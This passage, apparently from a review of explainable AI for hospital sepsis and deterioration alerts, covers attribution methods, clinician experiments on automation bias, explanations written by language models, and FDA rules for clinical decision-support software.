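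relevance passed from j to i = (aᵢ × wᵢⱼ⁺) / (sum of a × w⁺ over all neurons feeding j) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation (output) of the lower neuron i, Rⱼ is the relevance of the upper neuron j, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight between them if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares of relevance it gets from each.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2.1 and three neurons feed it, with activations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. Only the positive contributions, which total 0.7, receive a share of the relevance. The first neuron gets 0.4 / 0.7 × 2.1 = 1.2, the second gets 0.9, and the third gets 0, although it lowered the sum. The original form of the method keeps negative contributions and would give 1.68, 1.26 and −0.84, which also add up to 2.1.

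Lauritsen and colleagues chose the positive-only rule because it produces simpler explanations. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial, also reports that the rule was more stable on a deep image network. But it makes reassuring evidence look the same as irrelevant evidence. A doctor who suspects a false alarm would want to know if a normal blood pressure had considerably lowered the patient's estimated risk of sepsis, but the rule treats that effect as zero.

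For the inputs, another rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. If two inputs feed a neuron with weights of 0.6 and −0.3, the squares are 0.36 and 0.09, so the inputs get 80% and 20% of the neuron's relevance. A pulse of 60 gets the same share as a pulse of 160, because the measured value matters only indirectly, by affecting which neurons become active. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so an input that lowered the neuron's activation can still get a positive share. The display therefore cannot reliably separate worrying measurements from reassuring ones.

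One published display is for a patient with a 76.2% risk of sepsis. It shows a timeline of the past 24 hours for each of the ten most relevant inputs, with a dot for every measurement. Larger dots mark more relevant measurements. Red dots are values in the highest 5% for all patients, blue dots are in the lowest 5%, and purple dots are near the middle. Fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin are the most relevant. The dots for breathing and pulse grow towards the time of the prediction although the readings do not rise, apparently because the network gives recent values more weight. A hurried nurse could mistake the growing dots for a sign that the patient is getting worse.

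The only check on the quality of the explanations was an inspection by emergency doctors. Doctors can judge whether the reasons given make medical sense, but not whether the network used those reasons to calculate the risk score.

Relevance propagation may not always pass the second test. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tried the positive-only rule on networks that classify images. The relevance maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical. When the researchers replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, which ruins the predictions, the maps hardly changed, except that their signs occasionally flipped.

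The upper layers change little except the overall size of the relevance, because each layer's shares form a table with no negative numbers, and multiplying many such tables together gives a result that points in nearly the same direction whatever the starting values. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) adds that these methods tend to follow the input, so the maps look sensible even when the model's weights are random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some of the rules can also give relevance to an input that has no effect on the prediction.

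xAI-EWS has far fewer layers than the large image networks, and the problem grows with depth, so its explanations may be better. Lauritsen and colleagues could have checked by randomising the last layer and seeing whether the display changed, but they report no such test.

### Shapley values

SHAP, probably the most common attribution software in medicine, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In a risk score, the inputs are the players and the payoff is the difference between the patient's risk and a starting risk. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

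Suppose a model gives a risk of 5% without a patient's lactate or breathing rate, 15% with lactate alone, 10% with breathing rate alone, and 40% with both.

| Order | Points added by lactate | Points added by breathing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Breathing rate first | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

The SHAP values of 20 and 15 add up to 35 points, the full rise from 5% to 40%. But abnormal lactate alone adds only 10 points, and abnormal breathing alone adds only 5. The other 20 come from having both abnormalities at once, and SHAP splits them equally between the two inputs. A doctor who sees "lactate +20, breathing +15" would not know that the combination accounts for most of the increase.

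For n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in S. With 33 inputs there are 2³³ possible groups, or about 8.6 billion, so software usually samples them. Fast exact methods exist for some models, including decision trees.

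Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in values from a comparison group, and the choice of group changes the explanation. Take the invented regression again, with a patient who has 22 breaths a minute and a pulse of 112. Compared with a patient at 16 breaths and a pulse of 77 (the medians in Danish admissions without sepsis), breathing adds 0.15 × 6 = 0.90 to the sum and pulse adds 0.35. Compared with a group of breathless patients who average 24 breaths and a pulse of 100, breathing contributes −0.30 and pulse +0.12. Changing the comparison group has made the same patient's breathing rate a reassuring sign instead of the main reason for concern. Staff need to know the comparison group to interpret the explanation, so the display should state it.

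Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Creatinine and eGFR, for example, are largely the same measurement, so replacing one with another patient's value while keeping the other can produce a combination that no real patient has. The model then predicts risk for cases unlike any in its training data.

Developers can instead fill in only plausible values, but this also has a drawback. Suppose a model uses creatinine and ignores eGFR, and a high creatinine raises the risk from 5% to 25%. Since the creatinine level can be inferred from eGFR, knowing either one is enough to reach 25%. Whichever is added first gets all 20 points, so averaged over both orders, each gets 10. The explanation therefore gives eGFR half the credit although the model doesn't use it, much as the journalists' approximation of COMPAS gave weight to race.

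SHAP can also rank inputs by their average influence over all patients, but that ranking may not explain a particular alert. In the Abu Dhabi study, temperature ranked first and consciousness fifth, but the main contributors to the five highest risk predictions were blood pressure, consciousness and heart rate. Consciousness had little influence on average because few patients there had reduced consciousness, but it strongly affected the predictions for those who did.

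### Attention and counterfactuals

Some neural networks calculate attention weights, which set how much each hour or input counts in the next step. DeepSOFA, an intensive-care model that Lauritsen and colleagues describe, highlights the hours with the most weight. This shows which hours the network used most, but not how it used them. For example, an hour of low blood pressure and an hour of recovery could both get high weights. Rudin makes the same point with a picture of a dog, for which the attention maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

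A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would change the prediction. For example, the NEWS2 patient with a total of 7 would have scored 6 with a pulse of 110 instead of 112. Such explanations are useful for spotting borderline alerts but risky as a guide to treatment, because lowering a number does not always lower the patient's risk. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) showed ten clinicians statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%", and one praised them as actionable guidance for counselling patients. But the statement describes only how the model's output would change. To know whether the treatment works, doctors would need a trial, or at least a study designed to measure cause and effect.

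### When methods disagree

In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared explanations of deterioration predictions on the wards of a Brisbane hospital. They trained three models to predict a red-flag deterioration alert within eight hours, then listed the most important inputs for each. They used SHAP for boosted trees, the weights for logistic regression, and, for a neural network, deep Taylor decomposition, the family of rules behind xAI-EWS.

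| Rank | Boosted trees (SHAP) | Logistic regression (weights) | Neural network (deep Taylor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic pressure | Number of systolic readings | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of vital-sign recordings | Number of breathing-rate readings | Number of vital-sign recordings |
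| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Diastolic pressure | Oxygen saturation |

Only oxygen saturation appears on all three lists. Much of the disagreement may come from the models, since correlated vital signs let different models reach similar predictions from different inputs. The lists cover all patients together, so they don't show how often the reasons for a single alert would differ.

The lists also show why attributions are a poor guide to causes. A long stay does not make a patient deteriorate, so discharging ill patients sooner would not protect them. And if nurses took more readings because they were worried, they would learn nothing new from an attribution that correctly listed "number of recordings".

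Other clinical studies applied two methods to the same model. *Using Explainable AI to Cross-Validate Socio-economic Disparities Among Covid-19 Patient Mortality* (2023) compared SHAP with LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. The methods agreed on whether an input raised or lowered the risk of death for about 85% of inputs in the average patient and for 63% in the patient with the least agreement. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the two methods shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found almost no agreement, with rank correlations of at most 0.11 between methods.

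Such differences can arise even when neither method is faulty, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model's risk score climbs steeply between 16 and 26 breaths a minute and then levels off. For a patient at 32, small changes in breathing rate make no difference to the score, so LIME may give breathing rate almost no importance. SHAP compares the patient with typical ones and makes breathing rate the main reason for the score. Both are correct about the model, but a display labelled only "important factors" doesn't show whether importance was measured by small changes or by comparison with typical patients.

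LIME can even give different explanations for the same prediction each time it is run, because it generates the altered copies at random. *S-LIME* (2021) presents a more stable version. It tests stability on a sepsis model by explaining each of two patients 20 times and measuring how much the lists overlap. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) provides measures a hospital could use for similar checks, such as the share of top inputs that two methods have in common and the share on which they agree about direction. Agreement would not prove that an explanation is faithful, since two methods can share a weakness, such as trouble with correlated inputs. Strong disagreement about an alert is still a good reason not to base treatment on either list.

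### Predicting the treatment instead

In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) predicted which of ten treatments a patient flagged by eCART would need, instead of explaining why eCART had flagged the patient.

Doctors reviewed the charts of about 4,000 flagged stays at four American health systems, because a model trained on the treatments in hospital records would only copy current practice. They judged that 2,480 stays involved a real deterioration and recorded which treatments were lifesaving, including any that came too late or not at all. The team trained several types of model on data from three of the health systems and tested them on 622 stays at the fourth. The models used about 50 measurements, such as vital signs and blood tests, but no record of treatments.

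The table shows results for six of the treatments. The AUROCs are averages across model types, and "already treated" means treated within the 48 hours before the alert.

| Treatment | Patients who needed it | Already treated, of those | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, untreated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics and similar drugs | 48% | 67% | 0.788 | 0.761 |
| Rapid intravenous fluids | 37% | 39% | 0.722 | 0.700 |
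| Heart rhythm drugs | 18% | 77% | 0.866 | 0.822 |
| Blood transfusion | 10% | 30% | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| Drugs to support blood pressure | 8% | 8% | 0.669 | 0.666 |
| Anticoagulants | 6% | 64% | 0.660 | 0.585 |

The models were best at predicting which patients needed heart rhythm drugs, a need that often shows in the pulse, but three-quarters of those patients were already on them. Few patients who needed drugs to support their blood pressure had started them, so a recommendation could save more time for this group, but the predictions were much weaker. Transfusion looks the most promising because the predictions were good and most patients who needed one had not yet received it.

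An accurate attribution can still mislead a doctor. For example, heparin, a common anticoagulant, lengthens a clotting time that was one of the inputs. A model can therefore "predict" that a patient needs an anticoagulant from signs that the patient is already getting one. An attribution would correctly list the clotting time as a reason for the prediction, but a doctor might mistake the drug's effect for a sign of disease. Pulick and colleagues think such shortcuts partly explain why accuracy fell among untreated patients.

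On a ward, the recommendations would also appear for false alarms. The reviewers judged that nearly four in ten flagged stays involved no real deterioration, but the researchers excluded these stays from training and testing. Nobody yet knows what the models would recommend for such patients, or whether the recommendations would improve patients' outcomes. Two of the researchers receive royalties from eCART.

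### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of inputs into a paragraph that may read like a colleague's note. How faithful that paragraph is depends first on what information the language model receives.

*Explainable AI for Mental Health Emergency Returns* (2025), a study of patients who come back to the emergency department, used a language model to explain SHAP values in prose. The researchers checked 100 explanations. Of these, 99 completely matched the SHAP rankings and the records, and the other gave a figure as 92 instead of 93. Explanations produced this way still have SHAP's weaknesses, which may be harder to notice in prose than in a bar chart.

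Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, asked a small language model to explain the risk of death that boosted trees had predicted. They gave it the patient's data and the predicted risk, but no SHAP values. For 14 patients, they compared the model's reasons with the top three SHAP inputs, dividing the number of shared inputs by the number of different inputs across the two lists. The average score was 0.17, while two lists of three that share one input score 0.2. Half of the explanations had no inputs in common with the SHAP list.

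The team also tried four steps in sequence: interpret the data, apply guidelines, weigh possible diagnoses, and write the explanation. The score for use of clinical guidelines rose from 0.14 to 0.76, but the overlap with SHAP fell to 0.08. The explanations sounded more medical but seemed to contain less information about the model. The test used only 14 patients and one small language model, so the exact figures mean little, and a stronger model might do better. But no language model can reliably report how another model reached a prediction if it is given only the patient's data and the prediction.

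Missing data make the problem worse, because a fluent paragraph explaining a score can easily leave out that the most useful measurements were missing. In the cleaned data, lactate was missing for 81.5% of patients and temperature for 93.4%.

Language models may also add a diagnosis that is not part of the risk score. In an example from *NEURON* (2026), the narrative links high blood urea to cardiorenal syndrome, in which heart and kidney failure worsen each other. The suggestion may be good, but a reader cannot tell which parts of the narrative describe the risk model and which are the language model's own medical reasoning. *NEURON* used another language model to grade qualities such as plausibility and usefulness, and that model might also rate a story highly merely because it is convincing.

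Expert review can catch some of these faults. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a language model assessed risk from clinical notes, and a senior endocrinologist reviewed a few of its explanations. Some closely matched the expert's reasoning, while others sounded plausible but overemphasised weak or irrelevant signals.

*T-FIX* (2025) assesses explanations of sepsis risk against expert criteria, including a NEWS of 5 or more, a lactate of at least 2 mmol/l, and early orders for antibiotics or cultures. These criteria test whether an explanation contains what a sepsis specialist would look for. A language model could meet them by citing a high lactate even if the risk score it was explaining was based mostly on the patient's length of stay.

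## Do explanations help clinicians judge an alert?

In experiments so far, explanations have seldom helped clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Clinicians often rated software as more useful when it came with explanations, but their decisions changed little, and wrong advice did nearly as much harm with an explanation as without one. Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases, images and simulations, so the results may not hold on a real ward.

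### What a useful explanation would change

An explanation helps clinicians judge alerts if it leads them to act on more of the correct ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Suppose a ward gets 100 sepsis alerts, 15 of them correct, and without explanations staff act on 60% of both kinds. They respond to 9 patients with sepsis and 51 without it. With a helpful explanation, they might respond to 12 patients with sepsis and 34 without it, which is three more correct responses and 17 fewer needless ones. An explanation that only makes the software more convincing might lead them to act on 80% of all alerts. They would then reach the same 12 patients with sepsis but respond needlessly to 68 others, 17 more than with no explanation.

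Researchers can't distinguish between these two cases by asking clinicians whether they trust an explanation. They need an experiment that includes some advice they know is wrong. Following wrong advice because software gave it is called over-reliance, or automation bias.

### Biased advice about breathless patients

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. The participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They judged two cases unaided and then six with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw a heat map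 of the parts of the X-ray that influenced each rating, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Without any model, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how that changed.

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

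Both differences between the columns are in the direction we would expect if explanations helped. But they are small, and the 2.3-point benefit with the biased models could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even if the true benefit were 7.2 points, heat maps would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm.

The faults were fairly easy to see. The University of Michigan points out, for instance, that in patients over 80 some heat maps highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians who saw these heat maps still did much worse than they had alone. But a heat map on an X-ray is quite different from a list of vital signs, so clinicians might do better or worse with a ward alert.

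### Sepsis treatment advice

Two research groups ran experiments with the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Nobody knows the best dose for a given patient, so these experiments can show whether an explanation changes the doses doctors choose, but not whether it helps them choose better doses.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 American intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments on a screen for four past patients. The clinicians got no advice for one patient, a recommendation in plain text for another, the recommendation with a SHAP chart of five inputs for a third, and a ranking of five possible treatments for the last. The researchers picked moments when the software's advice differed from what most doctors had done.

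Clinicians chose the software's treatment about 42% of the time with every version, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice, a difference of two decisions out of the 24 made with each version. They rated advice with a SHAP chart 0.83 points more useful than plain text on a seven-point scale, and said it increased their confidence more. They also found cases harder when the software offered several treatments than when they worked alone. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the software could account for some of these differences. The chart explained how the software had grouped the patient with similar ones, but not why a particular dose was best for that group.

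Half the clinicians accepted some parts of the advice and refused or delayed others. They might accept the fluid but refuse the drug, or agree with the drug but wait two hours to see whether fluid was enough. Seven ignored the advice, three accepted or rejected it whole, and two always took some of it. Staff can also act on part of a sepsis alert, for example by sending a lactate test but holding back antibiotics. A study that records only "followed" or "dismissed" would miss these partial responses.

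A larger British experiment had a similar result. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each. The doctors' fluid prescriptions shifted by an average of 90 ml an hour when they saw the software's dose, and by 85 ml an hour when they saw it with a list of important inputs. Their doses of the blood-pressure drug shifted by the same amount with and without the list. Doctors who called the explanations useful followed the explained advice no more closely than those who did not. This is a good reason for caution about surveys like the one at Emory, where every clinician rated transparency as important.

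The same team then moved from written cases to a simulation suite with a mannequin, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. The doctors saw advice on a screen, some of it deliberately unsafe, with four kinds of explanation beside it. If doctors used explanations to catch bad advice, they should have studied the explanations more closely when the advice was unsafe.

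The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (pauses of the gaze) compared with 704 for safe advice. But nearly all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but a sample of 19 doctors is too small to confirm or rule out a difference. The doctors still seem to have caught the unsafe drug doses. Their final prescriptions differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. There was no such gap for fluids.

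### When an explanation is persuasive

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of showing people a program's assessment of a skin image: the prediction and its confidence alone, a heat map, similar images, and a paragraph written by a language model. In one part of the study, 623 people without medical training each had to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 images. The program was right about 10 of each person's 12.

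| Change in accuracy, lay participants | Bare prediction | Language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the software was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the software was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

The paragraph of explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the software was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the software was wrong. It improved accuracy overall only because the software was usually right. If people always reacted this way, adding an explanation to a prediction would help only if the software was right at least 58% of the time. At Tufts, about one sepsis flag in seven was right. The 58% is only an illustration, because nurses and doctors would react differently from lay people looking at moles, and they learn to doubt an alert that is usually false. But an explanation that improves decisions when a model is accurate can still make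 them worse when the model is often wrong.

In the other part of the study, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely skin disease from a picture. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw only a prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw the language model's explanation. Zewe, in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. The figures don't establish this, because the confidence interval for the difference ran from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

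Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted it. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because without help the physicians put the right disease first for only 11.5% of the pictures, which left few correct answers for wrong advice to change. In an earlier skin study that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong advice.

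One result does favour explanations. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much better when they had the language model's paragraphs (a correlation of 0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). A doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask for a second opinion, which might matter more on a ward than a few points of accuracy.

Other diagnostic studies provide little further evidence that explanations help. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Software raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the relevant areas raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance. In a thesis by Orlowska, clinicians who saw explained recommendations about admitting COVID-19 patients followed 86% of them, although only half were correct. That looks like serious over-reliance,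 but explanations may not be the cause, since nobody saw the recommendations without them.

### Hardly any evidence from live alerts

Unlike these experiments, the CONCERN trial involved real alerts about hospital patients, and staff could double-click the icon to see the factors behind an alert. But the trial compared units that had the whole display with units that had none of it, so it cannot show whether seeing the factors contributed to the fall in deaths.

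Reports from hospitals using sepsis alerts suggest that other factors, such as having an agreed response, may matter more than explanations. *Tempo* (2025) describes two alerts that one hospital team built in succession. The first detected patients who already had signs of severe sepsis, and staff found it largely redundant. The second predicted sepsis before it was obvious, and it changed care even less. The developers suggested that patients looked stable when the alert came and that staff had no agreed action to take. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports a survey about the introduction of an early-warning system, possibly one of these two, in which 30% of nurses but only 9% of doctors and other prescribers said an alert had changed what they did. Neither group would have learned what to do next from a list of the model's inputs.

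Developers add explanations to models far more often than anyone tests whether they help. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found that 64 studies reported some form of explanation, but few showed how the explanation would change clinicians' behaviour, reduce their uncertainty or improve outcomes.

A hospital group could properly test whether explanations help by attaching them to a random half of its alerts and recording which alerts staff act on. It would need about 350 correct alerts in each half to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share that staff act on. At the Tufts PPV of 14.5%, that means around 4,800 alerts in total, slightly more than the number of stays flagged in the Tufts study. About 4,100 of them would be false, enough to measure precisely whether staff dismissed more false alerts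 when given explanations. Clinicians would see alerts with and without explanations, though, and might carry habits from one kind to the other. Randomising whole wards would avoid this but require more patients.

### Why explanations fail

Clinicians fill in what an explanation leaves out. A chart may list low albumin as a reason for a high sepsis score without showing why it matters. One doctor may think of infection and another of poor nutrition. Either reason makes the score seem sensible, although the software contains neither. Clinicians have to work harder when they can't think of a reason. One clinician in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues expected the advice to depend on pressure in the central veins, but the chart showed a kidney measurement instead. The clinician said this "makes you try and guess where the recommendations are coming from". Another rejected the advice because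 the chart made no sense to them, though the advice may still have been good.

A chart of abnormal values also looks right even when the prediction is wrong, as with the patient who had just climbed the stairs. Suppose fast breathing tops the chart in 70% of true alerts and 60% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 70/60, or about 1.2. If 14.5% of all alerts are true, then 16.5% of those with fast breathing at the top are true, so reading the chart barely helps a nurse decide whether to believe the alert.

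If a score made perfect use of its inputs, listing those inputs couldn't separate true alerts from false ones among patients with the same score, because the score would already reflect all the information the inputs contain. An explanation can help only where the model has misused an input or the clinician has information the model lacks. In Sivaraman's study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would next collect more information at the bedside, for instance by doing an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether blood flow improved.

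Explanations also take time to read, and staff spend most of that time on false alarms. The British doctors took 83 seconds per written case with an explanation and 79 without. That difference is small and could be due to chance, but with 24 false alerts for each true one, a paragraph that takes 20 seconds to read would add more than eight minutes of reading per true alert.

### The case against explanations, and the replies

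In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods cannot justify an individual prediction to the clinician or patient it concerns, and that they may give false assurance. An attribution shows which inputs influenced the prediction, but the clinician still has to judge whether the model used them sensibly. A clinician who assumes that it did may find the prediction more convincing without having any more evidence that it is correct. Ghassemi and colleagues argued that hospitals should rely on thorough testing instead.

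Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* the same year. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they say such explanations give clinicians "ersatz understanding", because the complex model still makes the decision and the simplified reasons only seem to show how. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians unanimously rejected a display that summarised a ventilation model as simple rules. They feared that it would give a false sense of security and that inexperienced colleagues would learn unvalidated rules from it.

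The experiments mostly support the critics on single predictions, but explanations may still help developers. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of death in intensive care that used a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. The link holds in the records, but priests visit because staff or relatives already expect a death, so the predictions would go wrong if visiting habits changed. A developer who sees such an odd input across hundreds of patients can remove it before launch, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, but a doctor who sees it in a single alert can easily explain it away. The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment might have helped a developer for the same reason, even though they did little for clinicians who each saw three biased cases.

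In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations help people keep control of these systems, which clinical validation alone cannot guarantee. The point is fair for software that hospitals keep refitting, since a trial tests only one version. But explanations can help a clinician keep control only if they reveal when a prediction is wrong, and so far they have rarely done that.

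Better-designed explanations might help. The imaging review reports an experiment in which 118 people preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and to layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind xAI-EWS. They understood the counterfactuals better and trusted them more. However, the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is not necessarily a benefit, since the persuasive paragraphs in the skin study also produced it.

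### What to show instead

Software can withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, as COMPOSER does for unusual patients. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided on treatment for written cases of acute respiratory failure. When the software showed inaccurate predictions, clinicians relied on them too much. When it withheld them, unneeded treatment fell back to about the level without AI, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed it. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Clinicians who had used AI before did not make this mistake more often, so training might prevent it. The experiment withheld exactly the wrong predictions, whereas real software can only estimate which predictions are wrong.

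Clinicians can also make their own judgement before they see the software's. In the skin study, physicians were more likely to defer to the advice when they saw it first, and the increase was largest with language-model explanations, at 19 percentage points. Zewe quotes Ghassemi, who also worked on that study, as warning that both AI and explanations can "engage automation bias in humans". On a ward, the alert usually arrives first, but nurses could record how worried they are about each patient at the start of a shift, as they did at the Mayo Clinic, so that the alert can be compared with an independent judgement.

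There is less evidence for the other options. A timeline of vital signs shows actual readings that staff can check, and Australian clinicians asked for trends of this kind. However, none of these experiments compared a timeline with an attribution. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) suggest that doctors might follow advice more closely if it came with a range of uncertainty, but that would be an improvement only if they followed wrong advice less.

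A hospital could also print the alert's local track record, such as "14 of the last 100 alerts on this ward were sepsis". This gives staff a realistic starting point, but it is the same for every patient. Grouping past alerts by their main input would be more informative. If length of stay was the main input in 5% of true alerts and 25% of false ones, such an alert would have about a 3% chance of being right, and a nurse could reasonably check that patient last. The hospital would need enough past alerts to make this figure reliable, and would have to recalculate it whenever the model changed.

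## What explanation does the law require?

For early warning scores, American and European law mainly require information about the model and instructions that help staff interpret its output. Neither generally requires an explanation of each alert. Patients in the European Union have some rights to an explanation of decisions about them, but these rights seldom cover an alert that a nurse or doctor assesses before acting.

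People often confuse these three demands, but eCART illustrates the differences. Disclosure about the model covers which patients the developers trained it on and how accurate it was in tests. Instructions for interpretation help a nurse understand what a score of 97 means. About one in seven scores of 97 or more came before a death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, according to the FDA summary copied in Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite (“eCART”)*. A reason for one prediction would be, for example, that this patient's score rose because of fast breathing last night. Developers can write the disclosure and the instructions once, before launch, but the software has to produce reasons for each alert.

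### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
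2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a healthcare professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Developers therefore have to provide an explanation only if they want their software to be exempt from device regulation. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the data used to develop it and the validation results. It also recommends that the output include information about the individual patient, such as missing values. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not qualify for the exemption, partly because doctors cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendation.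 The guidance isn't binding, and this example is the closest it comes to recommending that software give reasons for individual predictions.

Even a perfect explanation would not exempt a sepsis alert from regulation as a medical device. The FDA considers that clinicians facing an urgent decision are unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, and software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration.

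Neither example mentions machine learning, so an automatic alert based on a traditional score could also be a device. The FDA has cleared at least one simple score, BedsidePEWS, which combines seven vital signs in children. Nurses who add up NEWS2 points on paper are not using software, so the question doesn't arise.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance listed tools that predict sepsis and deterioration among those the agency should regulate, as TechTarget reported. Under that guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers urgency under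 the fourth criterion instead, and still has not defined "time-critical".

The revision also relaxed the policy on software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score or probability counted as a device, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the same software if it predicted a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours.

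Most early warning scores predict events within about a day, so these changes make little difference to them. But the assumption that staff have no time to review an alert is questionable. In the comparison at Yale, eCART's median lead time at the higher threshold was 11 hours, easily long enough to read an explanation. The developer of a score that predicts kidney injury 72 hours ahead could argue even more strongly that its alerts are not urgent. The FDA might disagree, since it treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical.

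### Scores the FDA has cleared or authorised

A company can get FDA clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no such product exists, the company can ask the FDA to create a new category, as Prenosis did for the Sepsis ImmunoScore. The table lists the main products for wards and emergency departments.

| Product | Decision | Inputs | What staff see |
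|---|---|---|---|
| Rothman Index | Cleared May 2018 | Vital signs, nursing assessments, blood tests | Score, its trend and the underlying data |
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | Authorised April 2024 | Up to 22, including two infection or inflammation markers | Score and one of four risk bands |
| eCARTv5 | Cleared June 2024 | Vital signs, blood tests, demographics | Score, its trend and the odds of deterioration within 24 hours |
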